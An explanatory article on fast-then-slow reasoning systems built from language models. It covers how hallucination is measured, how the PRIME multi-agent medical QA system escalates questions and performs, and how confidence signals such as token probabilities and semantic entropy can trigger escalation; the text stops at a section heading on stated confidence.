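# Fast-then-slow reasoning in language models, and whether it reduces hallucination

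## What the terms mean and how hallucination is measured

Fast-then-slow reasoning is a way of building question-answering systems from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The system answers at once, checks whether the answer looks reliable, and uses more computation only if it doesn't. Designers want it to answer easy questions with little computation and hard ones with fewer hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

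One question in a public test set is "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" The system first writes a fast answer, with little or no reasoning and no lookup. Suppose it puts Picasso's death in 1975 and names *Wish You Were Here*. A trigger, which consists of a signal and a rule, then determines whether the system escalates the question to the slow path. The signal might be doubt about the year, and the rule sets how much doubt is needed to escalate. If the trigger fires, the slow path might split the question in two, look up the year of Picasso's death (1973) and the band's albums, and return *The Dark Side of the Moon* as the final answer. If the trigger doesn't fire, the incorrect fast answer becomes the final answer.

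Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIME*, built a system on this plan. A "Quick Thinking Agent" writes the fast answer, a "Reflection Agent" reviews it, and further agents plan, search and weigh evidence if the review turns up a problem. (An agent here is a language model with one assigned job.)

Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized psychology's dual-process theory, which separates quick intuition ("System 1") from effortful deliberation ("System 2"). AI researchers adopted the two labels between roughly 2019 and 2021, and Tran and colleagues use them for the two halves of PRIME.

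### Inside the model and outside it

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model can receive as four tokens: D, EEP, SEE and K. The model doesn't receive the separate letters, so it can miscount them. When asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

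This kind of reasoning text is called thinking, or, in an older term, chain of thought. In many models, the user can turn it on or off or set its length. Thinking was enough in the letter-counting case because the model needed no new fact about the world. To answer the Picasso question, however, the model needs to know a year, and if it has no record of that year, thinking longer won't supply it.

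A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state without looking anything up. The name comes from the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge has predictable gaps. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a model that has completed only the first stage of training should err on at least roughly the share of facts that occur only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text occur once, one should expect false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. A system can work around these gaps through retrieval, which fetches documents from outside the model and adds them to its input, or through abstention, in which the model declines to answer or writes "I don't know".

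### Three measures

"Hallucination" has no single definition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for plausible but false statements. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows earlier work in separating factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness errors, which involve the supplied documents or instructions. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), the hallucination rate includes any answer the model gives when it should have abstained, so in a test without supporting evidence, even a correct guess counts as a hallucination.

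For short factual questions the usual practice is simpler. A grader sorts every response into correct (*c*), incorrect (*i*) or abstained (*a*), and the incorrect ones count as hallucinations, since the model could have declined. Three numbers follow:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination ratio = *i* / (*c* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate among misses = *i* / (*i* + *a*)

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) use the hallucination ratio in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. It is the chance that a user gets a false answer. The rate among misses comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which calls it the "hallucination rate" and also counts partly correct answers in the denominator. It is the chance that a model without the right answer gives a wrong one anyway.

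Now suppose a developer adds a slow path to a system and runs the same 100 questions before and after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong | 20 | 45 |
| Declined | 50 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 40% |
| Hallucination ratio | 20% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate among misses | 29% (20 of 70) | 75% (45 of 60) |

The system now answers 35 more questions, which gives 10 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones. Reporting only accuracy would show the ten-point improvement but not the additional wrong answers. Whether the trade is good depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, the change is worth 10 − 25*L*, which is positive only when *L* is below 0.4. The trade may be fine for a pub quiz, but it plainly isn't for drug doses.

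Single scores that combine right and wrong answers depend on a choice of *L*, which is sometimes left unstated. Jackson and colleagues subtract wrong answers from right ones at equal weight, and on their index the example falls from 10 to −5. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the harmonic mean (an average that the lower number pulls down) of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. On that score the same example rises from 0.40 to 0.43, because a guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. Here that threshold is 20%, and 10 right out of 35 is above it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their score rewards some guessing, and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as the alternative.

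Accuracy and error rate can also diverge in real models. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. The older model was two points more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

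The two hallucination measures can also diverge. If a system goes from 30 right, 20 wrong and 50 declined to 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined, its hallucination ratio stays at 20% because it gives as many false answers as before. The rate among misses rises from 29% to 50% because the system now correctly answers 30 questions it used to decline. The ratio is the more direct measure for someone deciding whether to trust a system's output, while the rate among misses better indicates whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly. Comparing results from two papers therefore requires checking which denominator each one uses.

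Besides missing this difference, accuracy rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They add that search doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

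In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. This reduced both wrong answers and accuracy for all four models. A developer judging by accuracy would therefore have rejected the safeguard. When the researchers stated the penalty for errors in the question, the models scored higher with the safeguard than without it at every penalty they tried.

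### What the tests contain

Seven tests supply most of the evidence on fast-then-slow systems. Several consist of multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining two or more facts.

- SimpleQA, by Wei and colleagues, has 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Models may decline.
- FRAMES, by Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, has 824 questions that need between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles, the Picasso question among them. Its own grading checks only for a match with the reference answer and has no category for declining.
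- MedQA, by Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, takes multiple-choice questions from medical board exams, usually a patient's history and four options. Declining is not an option.
- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has about 113,000 questions, most of which join facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Declining earns nothing.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA, by Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, has 192,606 questions generated from templates, such as who Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather was. Declining earns nothing.
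- MuSiQue, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, chains simple questions into ones of two to four hops, such as who succeeded the first president of Namibia. The standard version gives nothing for declining; a separate "Full" version adds questions that the supplied text cannot answer.
- AA-Omniscience, by Jackson and colleagues, has 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics. Models get no tools, and the instructions tell them to abstain unless they are confident.

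A model can sometimes answer a question in fewer hops than its label states. Trivedi and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question that seems to require identifying who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect* (Kurt Vonnegut) and then naming the satirical novel that made him famous. The supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip the first step and still be right. They built MuSiQue to filter out such shortcuts. Without shortcuts, errors compound, so a model that gets each hop right 90% of the time, independently, answers at most 66% of four-hop questions correctly.

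Even when a test allows abstention, the wording of the instructions can affect results more than the differences between models do. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". With that prompt, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers gave both models different instructions, and those for GPT-5 mini didn't mention declining. We can still compare each of these two models with itself at different amounts of thinking, but comparing GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio with another model's is much less reliable.

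Grading adds some noise. In SimpleQA, a second language model grades the responses. It disagreed with human readers on only 2 of 300, but Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions have faulty reference answers or other defects. Hedged answers are harder to grade. The original SimpleQA rules mark an answer incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference, even if the answer is hedged. The revised rules in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) count a hedged answer as not attempted if it offers several candidates and settles on none, so a change of rubric alone can stop a response from being counted as a hallucination.

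### Exact match and F1

HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue use two automatic scores, exact match and F1, that go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension test. Both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to an accepted answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of words in the model's answer that occur in the accepted answer, and recall is the share of words in the accepted answer that occur in the model's. If a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions.

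Exact match is strict about wording. Human answers to SQuAD's questions scored only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, mostly because people included or left out inessential words. For example, one person answered "monsoon trough" and another answered "movement of the monsoon trough". If the accepted answer is the short phrase, the long one scores zero on exact match and 0.67 on F1, though it isn't false. Lists of alternative wordings help, and researchers still score MuSiQue by exact match against its official aliases, as in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026).

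F1 has the opposite weakness, because it can give a false answer a high score. In one example from Ho and colleagues, the model must name the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The right answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter. A model that instead names the father, John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, gets five of the six words right and an F1 of 0.83. That is higher than the score for the harmless paraphrase about the monsoon, and "I don't know" would have scored zero.

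Exact match and multiple-choice scores don't distinguish hallucinations from other errors. A wrong letter on MedQA may come from an invented fact, a misread lab value, or a forced guess. An answer that fails exact match may be a fabrication, an abstention, or a correct answer worded differently. Even when Krishna and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro every article it needed for FRAMES, it missed 27% of the questions. About 80% of those misses involved calculation, reading tables, or a final conversion step, so some were presumably arithmetic errors on true facts. Zhao and colleagues regraded FRAMES with SimpleQA's three labels, which at least separates wrong answers from declined ones. MedQA results can't be regraded this way because the model had to pick a letter.

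## One complete system, step by step, and the arithmetic of escalation

PRIME has all the parts of a fast-then-slow system, and Tran and colleagues reported separate results for the questions it answered fast and the ones it escalated. Two of PRIME's eight agents handle every question, and the other six make up the slow path.

### From the question to the final answer

Vals AI's *MedQA*, a page of test results, reprints a MedQA question that works as an example. A 27-year-old woman has chronic bronchitis and a genetic disease caused by a mutation in a chloride transporter. Her brother has similar infections and is infertile. The model must choose which of four statements is most likely true of a vitamin deficiency her illness could cause. The disease is cystic fibrosis, which impairs the absorption of fat and therefore of vitamin K. Blood needs vitamin K to clot, so the correct option is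 a prolonged clotting time.

The Quick Thinking Agent receives the question and writes a chain of subquestions in a single output, each followed by its subanswer. For this question, the subquestions might be which disease the woman has, which vitamins such patients lack, and which option fits. The last subanswer is the fast answer. PRIME's fast stage still writes about a page of steps, but it looks nothing up and makes only one attempt.

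The Reflection Agent receives that chain and checks whether each subanswer follows from its subquestion, whether the chain ignores any key information, and whether the conclusion has support. If it finds no problem, the fast answer becomes the final answer. Otherwise, it escalates the question. Escalation therefore depends on a model's written judgment of the chain, whereas many other systems use a numerical confidence score.

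Otherwise the slow path starts again from the original question. The Planning Agent splits it into finer subquestions, each aimed at one piece of knowledge. The Search Agent decides which of these the model can answer from parametric knowledge. For the rest, it writes queries and retrieves documents from a collection such as medical textbooks. The Reading Agent turns the documents into a short summary of the relevant facts, which here would include the link between cystic fibrosis and vitamin K.

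The Hypothesis Agent uses the question to write a candidate explanation for each answer option, for example that the woman lacks vitamin K and her blood clots slowly. The Integration Agent receives these hypotheses and the summary, marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or inconclusive, and combines the supported ones with their evidence. The Decision Agent ranks the results and returns the best-supported option. It has no instruction to decline to answer if the evidence is poor, at least in the design Tran and colleagues describe.

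### Results against other systems

Tran and colleagues ran PRIME on two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tested both models on three multiple-choice medical tests, MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU-Medical, and the larger model also on three multi-hop tests. The strongest competing method overall was Search-o1, in which a model looks up documents while it reasons. The table gives accuracy for the medical tests and exact match for the others, in percent.

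| Test | Search-o1, 8B | PRIME, 8B | Search-o1, 70B | PRIME, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 73.1 | 76.9 | 83.2 | 87.5 |
| MedMCQA | 62.1 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 78.9 |
| MMLU-Medical | 79.2 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| MuSiQue | – | – | 30.4 | 35.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | – | – | 63.3 | 68.8 |
| HotpotQA | – | – | 41.7 | 46.5 |

PRIME leads by 3.8 to 5.8 points everywhere. The consistency of that margin over six tests is better evidence than any single row.

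The gain over a plain model is harder to determine. In the PRIME experiments, Llama 3.3 70B with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting scored 76.5% on MedQA, 11 points below PRIME. Vals AI got 84.8% from the older Llama 3.1 70B without agents, on a sample of 2,000 MedQA questions. The prompts and samples differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but part of the 11-point gain may come from a weak baseline. For the 8B model, the two sources report similar scores, 61.5% and 62.6%.

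The paper also compares PRIME with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which scored 84.0% and 85.6% on MedQA in its table. That comparison is now out of date. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, a month before Tran and colleagues published PRIME in the AAAI proceedings. By April, Vals AI had stopped running MedQA on new models because almost all of them scored above 95%.

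### Fast only, slow only, and both

Tran and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes components to find out which ones matter. They tested the 70B model on 250 MedQA questions. The fast path alone answered 201 correctly (80.4%), the slow path alone 215 (86.0%), and the complete system 218 (87.2%).

PRIME returns the slow answer on escalated questions and the fast answer on the others. Its lead of 17 questions over the fast path must therefore come from the escalated questions. Its lead of three over the slow path must come from the questions it kept, where the fast answers were right three more times than the slow ones. (This assumes that each path gave the same answers in all three runs, which is unlikely to be exactly true.)

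Three questions are too few to build on. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on shared test questions and found a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between two accuracies:

standard error ≈ √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

Here *p* is the accuracy and *N* the number of questions. At 86% accuracy on 250 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and a difference should be roughly twice that to be taken seriously. The 6.8-point lead over the fast path easily exceeds this threshold. The 1.2-point lead over the slow path is only about half of one standard error, so the ablation gives no good reason to think that PRIME is more accurate than its own slow path run on every question.

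It does suggest that the trigger chooses better than chance. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) uses random escalation as the baseline. If a system escalates a random share of questions, its expected accuracy lies on a straight line between fast-only and slow-only accuracy. Escalating a random 30% of these questions would give about 82.1%. PRIME's 87.2% is above every point on that line, though only just above slow-only accuracy.

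The case for selective escalation thus rests mainly on cost. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, give the expected cost per question for a system with two stages:

expected cost = fast cost + escalation rate × slow cost

The system produces a fast answer for every question, including those it escalates to the slow path. It therefore uses less compute than always running the slow path only if the share of questions it doesn't escalate exceeds the ratio of fast-path compute to slow-path compute. For PRIME, fast-path compute includes the Reflection Agent's review. Suppose the slow path uses five times as much compute as the fast answer and review together, and the system escalates 30.8% of questions, as PRIME did in an experiment discussed below. The expected compute per question is then 1 + 0.308 × 5 = 2.54 units instead of 5, a saving of about half. At that escalation rate, the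 system saves nothing if the slow path uses less than about 1.45 times as much compute as the fast path.

Tran and colleagues report that PRIME generated far fewer tokens than Search-o1 or self-consistency, which samples many answers and takes a majority vote. They count only generated tokens, though, and a model that uses retrieval also has to process the documents it fetches. The most important comparison here is between PRIME and its own slow path, but the ablation lists accuracies without token counts, so the savings can't be calculated from it.

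The remaining rows of the ablation take the slow path apart:

| Slow path, run on every question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All six agents | 86.0% |
| Without Reading | 84.8% |
| Without Integration | 84.2% |
| Without Hypothesis and Integration | 83.6% |
| Without Reading and Integration | 82.8% |
| Without Reading, Hypothesis and Integration | 81.4% |
| Hypothesis and Decision only | 80.6% |

The last row is the only one without retrieval, and its score is almost the same as the fast path's 80.4%. On these questions, writing hypotheses and choosing among them didn't help unless the model also had documents. Documents alone didn't help much either, since planning and searching followed directly by a decision reached 81.4%. The advantage seems to require both the documents and the agents that process them. However, most differences between neighboring rows are within the noise, so the ranking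 of individual agents means little. Three of the values can't come from a single run, since 84.2% of 250 questions, for example, is 210.5. Averaging two runs could produce such values.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

A short formula separates the work of the trigger from the work of the slow path. Let *e* be the escalation rate, *k* the accuracy of the answers the system keeps, and *s* the accuracy of the final answers to escalated questions. Out of *N* questions, the system keeps (1 − *e*)*N* and gets a fraction *k* of them right. It escalates *eN* and gets a fraction *s* of those right. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

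accuracy = (1 − *e*)*k* + *es*

The errors split in the same way:

error rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *k*) + *e*(1 − *s*)

The first term counts missed escalations, which are wrong fast answers that the trigger let through. The second counts failed escalations, where the system used the slow path and still got the answer wrong. A better slow path can reduce only the second term.

Tran and colleagues published the counts needed for this calculation. They took 500 questions from Amboss, a commercial question bank for medical students and doctors, with 100 from each of five difficulty levels.

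| Level | Escalated | Kept answers right | Escalated answers right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 12 | 85 of 88 | 12 of 12 | 97 |
| Easy | 18 | 76 of 82 | 14 of 18 | 90 |
| Medium | 30 | 60 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 84 |
| Hard | 50 | 28 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 60 |
| Very hard | 44 | 20 of 56 | 24 of 44 | 44 |
| All | 154 | 269 of 346 | 106 of 154 | 375 |

So *e* = 30.8%, *k* = 77.7% and *s* = 68.8%, and the formula gives 0.692 × 0.777 + 0.308 × 0.688, or 75%. Of the 125 errors, 77 were missed escalations and 48 were failed escalations. Answering all 154 escalated questions correctly would have raised accuracy only to 84.6%, because the 77 wrong fast answers were never escalated.

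The trigger performed worst on the hardest questions. Escalations rose from 12 on the easiest level to 50 on the fourth, then fell to 44 on the fifth and hardest. At that level, the Reflection Agent approved 56 fast answers, 36 of which were wrong. Tran and colleagues conclude from these counts that the agent correctly identifies when fast thinking is insufficient. That fairly describes the trend over the first four levels, but not the fifth. The computation saved on those 36 questions was no real benefit, since users would have received false answers.

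A better trigger could also have escalated the 77 questions the system missed. If the slow path had done as well on them as on the other escalated questions of the same level, the system would have answered about 49 more correctly, for an accuracy of roughly 85% at an escalation rate of 46%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because questions whose errors the trigger misses may also be harder for the slow path.

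The overall figures depend on the mix of questions. AMBOSS ranks questions by how often its users answer them correctly, and the five levels hold 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the bank, according to its help page *Question difficulty*. Sampling 100 questions from each level therefore includes far too many very hard ones. Weighting the levels by their true shares gives an accuracy of 82.8% and an escalation rate of 26.5%. Missed escalations still make up 61% of the errors, almost the same share as before, so the sampling doesn't explain the trigger's weakness.

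### The missing number

The fast path's *k* = 77.7% and the slow path's *s* = 68.8% come from different questions, because the trigger was designed to send the doubtful ones to the slow path, so the gap doesn't show that the fast path is more accurate. Tran and colleagues overlook this on the easy level, where the fast path got 93% right and the slow path 78%. They take the gap as a sign that deep reasoning is often unnecessary for straightforward questions. But the slow path answered only 18 of those questions, all of which the Reflection Agent had marked as suspect. If the fast answers to them were mostly wrong, 14 right out of 18 is a large improvement.

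The comparison needs one more quantity, *f*, the accuracy that the fast answers would have had on the escalated questions. Without escalation the system's accuracy would have been (1 − *e*)*k* + *ef*, so

gain from escalation = *e*(*s* − *f*)

Tran and colleagues don't give *f* for the Amboss questions. If the trigger escalated only wrong answers, *f* is zero and escalation gained 21.2 points. If all 154 escalated fast answers were right, escalation lost 9.6 points. The published counts are consistent with any result in this range. Escalation very likely helped on Amboss, given the 17-question improvement on MedQA, but the size of the gain is unknown.

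A trigger based on flaws in the reasoning will also escalate some right answers, since flawed reasoning can still lead to the right option. If 89 of the 154 fast answers had been right, escalation would have gained 3.4 points instead of 21.2.

Even *f* doesn't show how many right answers the slow path overturned. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) breaks the net gain into the probability of correcting a wrong answer minus the probability of overturning a right one. In the hypothetical case above, PRIME would have ended with 17 more right answers than the fast path. That could mean 17 corrections and no reversals, or 50 corrections and 33 reversals. The accuracy is the same, but in the second case the slow path has given 33 people a false answer in place of a true one. A developer can measure both probabilities with little extra work by saving the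 fast answer to every escalated question and grading it along with the final one.

Whether escalation helps also depends on how much the two paths have in common. Bouchard notes that a confidence score may track a question's general difficulty, in which case the next model also misses many of the escalated questions. He tested this with simulated scores, all equally good at ranking the first model's right answers above its wrong ones. On SimpleQA, when the score reflected only the first model's own errors, it beat random escalation by an average of 3.2 points. When it reflected mainly shared difficulty, it did 1.8 points worse than random. PRIME is vulnerable to this problem because both of its paths run on the same Llama model. Retrieval makes the slow path somewhat independent by adding facts the model may lack, but the model still has to interpret them.

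A second stage can also help even if it is weaker overall, provided it does better on the questions it receives, because *e*(*s* − *f*) depends only on those questions. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example from a different task, judging whether a text contains a hallucination. The system starts with its strongest model and passes that model's least confident judgments to another. For three of five types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20–30% of the items, and eventually fell at higher rates. For a fourth type, every tested rate of escalation lowered accuracy. So no single escalation rate is right in general, and a rate tuned on one kind of question may lower accuracy on another.

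### Expert ratings and anchoring

Tran and colleagues also asked two medical experts, who had both passed the US licensing exam, to judge the agents' outputs on 100 MedQA questions. The experts rated each output as correct or incorrect for its task, considering factual accuracy, reasoning and medical soundness, and settled disagreements by discussion. The system was apparently better at finding information than at weighing it. The experts approved 96% of the plans, 94% of the searches and 93% of the summaries, but approval was lower for the later agents, at 82% for hypotheses, 84% for integration and 87% for decisions.

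Multiplying those ratings doesn't give the pipeline's success rate. If the six agents failed independently and every one had to succeed, the pipeline would answer only about half the questions correctly, far below the 86% that the slow path achieved in the ablation. The failures may fall on the same questions, or later agents may often recover from earlier mistakes. With only four or so options per question, the system may also choose the right answer through faulty reasoning.

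The Reflection Agent's 91% rating looks hard to reconcile with the 77 errors it let through on Amboss. Part of the explanation may be that the MedQA questions were easier. The share of fast answers that were already right also matters. If a decision counts as correct when it keeps a right answer or escalates a wrong one, a trigger that never escalated would have scored 80.4% on the ablation's questions, because most of the fast answers were right. On the hardest Amboss level, the Reflection Agent wrongly kept 36 answers out of 100, so it could have scored at most 64% by the same standard.

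Tran and colleagues' error analysis partly explains the failed escalations. The model often stayed "anchored to its initial hypotheses" even when the evidence contradicted them. Retrieval can't correct an answer if the model doesn't revise it after reading the documents. Starting over from the original question doesn't prevent this, because the Hypothesis Agent chooses its explanations before the Integration Agent compares them with the evidence.

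Later clinical studies describe similar behavior outside PRIME. In one case from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a model settled on infection as the diagnosis and kept it through three rounds of investigation. It never identified the patient's relapsed bone-marrow disease, although molecular data were available by then. In another case, a model inferred HIV from two drugs on the patient's medication list, then stuck with a diagnosis of an HIV-associated cancer. The same drugs are standard for preventing infection after chemotherapy, and relapsed lymphoma was the more likely diagnosis.

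Newer models still have this problem. *CLIMB* (2026) simulates consultations with patients who have two conditions at once. In cases designed so that both were equally severe, GPT-5.6 was about twice as likely to identify the condition whose findings came first in the conversation, even though it had been prompted not to stop at one diagnosis.

### Accuracy is all that PRIME's tests measure

Tran and colleagues write that selective deliberation and grounding answers in documents both reduce the hallucinations of purely intuitive reasoning. They report accuracy on the medical tests and exact match and F1 on the others. None of these metrics counts invented facts, and no experiment compares the number of false statements before and after escalation. The expert ratings come closest to measuring hallucination because the experts considered factual accuracy, but they rated no fast answers for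 comparison.

If every wrong answer counted as a hallucination, the hallucination ratio on Amboss would be 25%, but this is just 100% minus accuracy, so it would add no information. The hallucination rate among misses would be 100%, because PRIME answered every question and all 125 misses were wrong answers. Changing the trigger or the slow path could not lower that rate unless the system could also decline to answer. A natural point to abstain would be when the Integration Agent marks hypotheses as inconclusive, which it already does for some, but the Decision Agent picks an option anyway.

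## How a system decides that its first answer is not good enough

Most of PRIME's errors on the Amboss questions were wrong fast answers that its trigger failed to flag. PRIME has a model review the fast answer, but designers can instead use the probabilities of the words in the answer, agreement among repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, its internal activations, or the question alone. These signals differ in how much computation they need and in which errors they miss.

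### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that 60% of the answers with a score of 0.6 are right. It discriminates if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. A score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless to a trigger, because no threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Suppose instead that the six right answers score 0.99 and the four wrong ones 0.95. These scores are badly calibrated, since they imply almost no errors, but a trigger that escalates answers scoring below 0.97 would escalate exactly the four wrong ones.

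The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance, and the second score has an AUROC of 1. For calibration, researchers often use expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bins by confidence. This error is zero for the constant score and about 0.37 for the second score, if both of the second score's values fall in the same bin.

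Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that the limit on current models is their discrimination, the ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC (a measure of discrimination) of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from about 0.95. Most published AUROCs for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. A different simulated distribution of scores would change the size of these losses, but not the general problem.

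A fast-then-slow system would escalate those answers instead of discarding them, so it wouldn't lose the correct ones outright. But in the simulated case it would escalate roughly 60 of every 100 questions, 39 of which it had already answered correctly, and this would use up most of the compute that the fast path saves. If the slow path used five times as much compute as the fast one, the system would use about 4 units per question, against 5 for running the slow path every time.

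Yona and colleagues propose "faithful uncertainty" as a way around the trade-off. The model would still answer, but in words that match its internal confidence, which would also determine when it searches. They count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a suitably hedged wrong answer doesn't count. A hedged guess may serve the user better than no answer or an overconfident one, but a hallucination rate under this definition isn't comparable with one that counts every wrong answer.

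### The probability of the answer's tokens

The cheapest signal is a by-product of writing the answer. A model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the product is the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) uses these probabilities, with no additional model call, to decide when to retrieve. On HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, answers given without retrieval became less accurate as the threshold allowed more uncertain ones.

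Multiplying the token probabilities to score an answer penalizes longer answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Averaging over the tokens fixes this, but it doesn't separate uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty about the wording. A model that always names Paris as France's capital may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

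FLARE, a retrieval system from 2023, checks each sentence as the model writes it. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the model drafts its next sentence, and the system runs a search if the probability of any token in the draft falls below a threshold. Uncertainty about phrasing alone can therefore trigger a search. Guo, Gu and colleagues tested FLARE on five sets of factual questions in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), and it triggered a search on 99% of the questions.

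Token probabilities aren't always available. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) could not get usable ones for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 through the service they used.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

A system can avoid the wording problem by asking the same question several times and comparing what the answers mean. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the standard method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. The model writes ten answers with some randomness. A second program then groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, and

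semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If the ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be zero (−1 × ln 1) if all ten answers had the same meaning, and about 2.30 (ln 10) if each had a different meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes named the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and tests, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed without this grouping reached 0.69, as did P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

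The grouping step also makes mistakes. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. The larger drawback is the extra computation, since ten samples require ten more generations per question, plus comparisons of up to 45 pairs of answers in both directions. If a system's slow path is one search and one more answer, the trigger could easily take more computation than the slow path.

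Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats. If a model gives the same wrong year ten times out of ten, all its answers fall into one group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if they were all right. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, which abstains when two answers disagree, also misses repeated errors. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim to detect only "confabulations", errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

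In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the answer a model gives without randomness with 15 randomly sampled answers, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. As models improve, comparing samples therefore misses a growing share of the remaining errors.

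### Confidence stated in words

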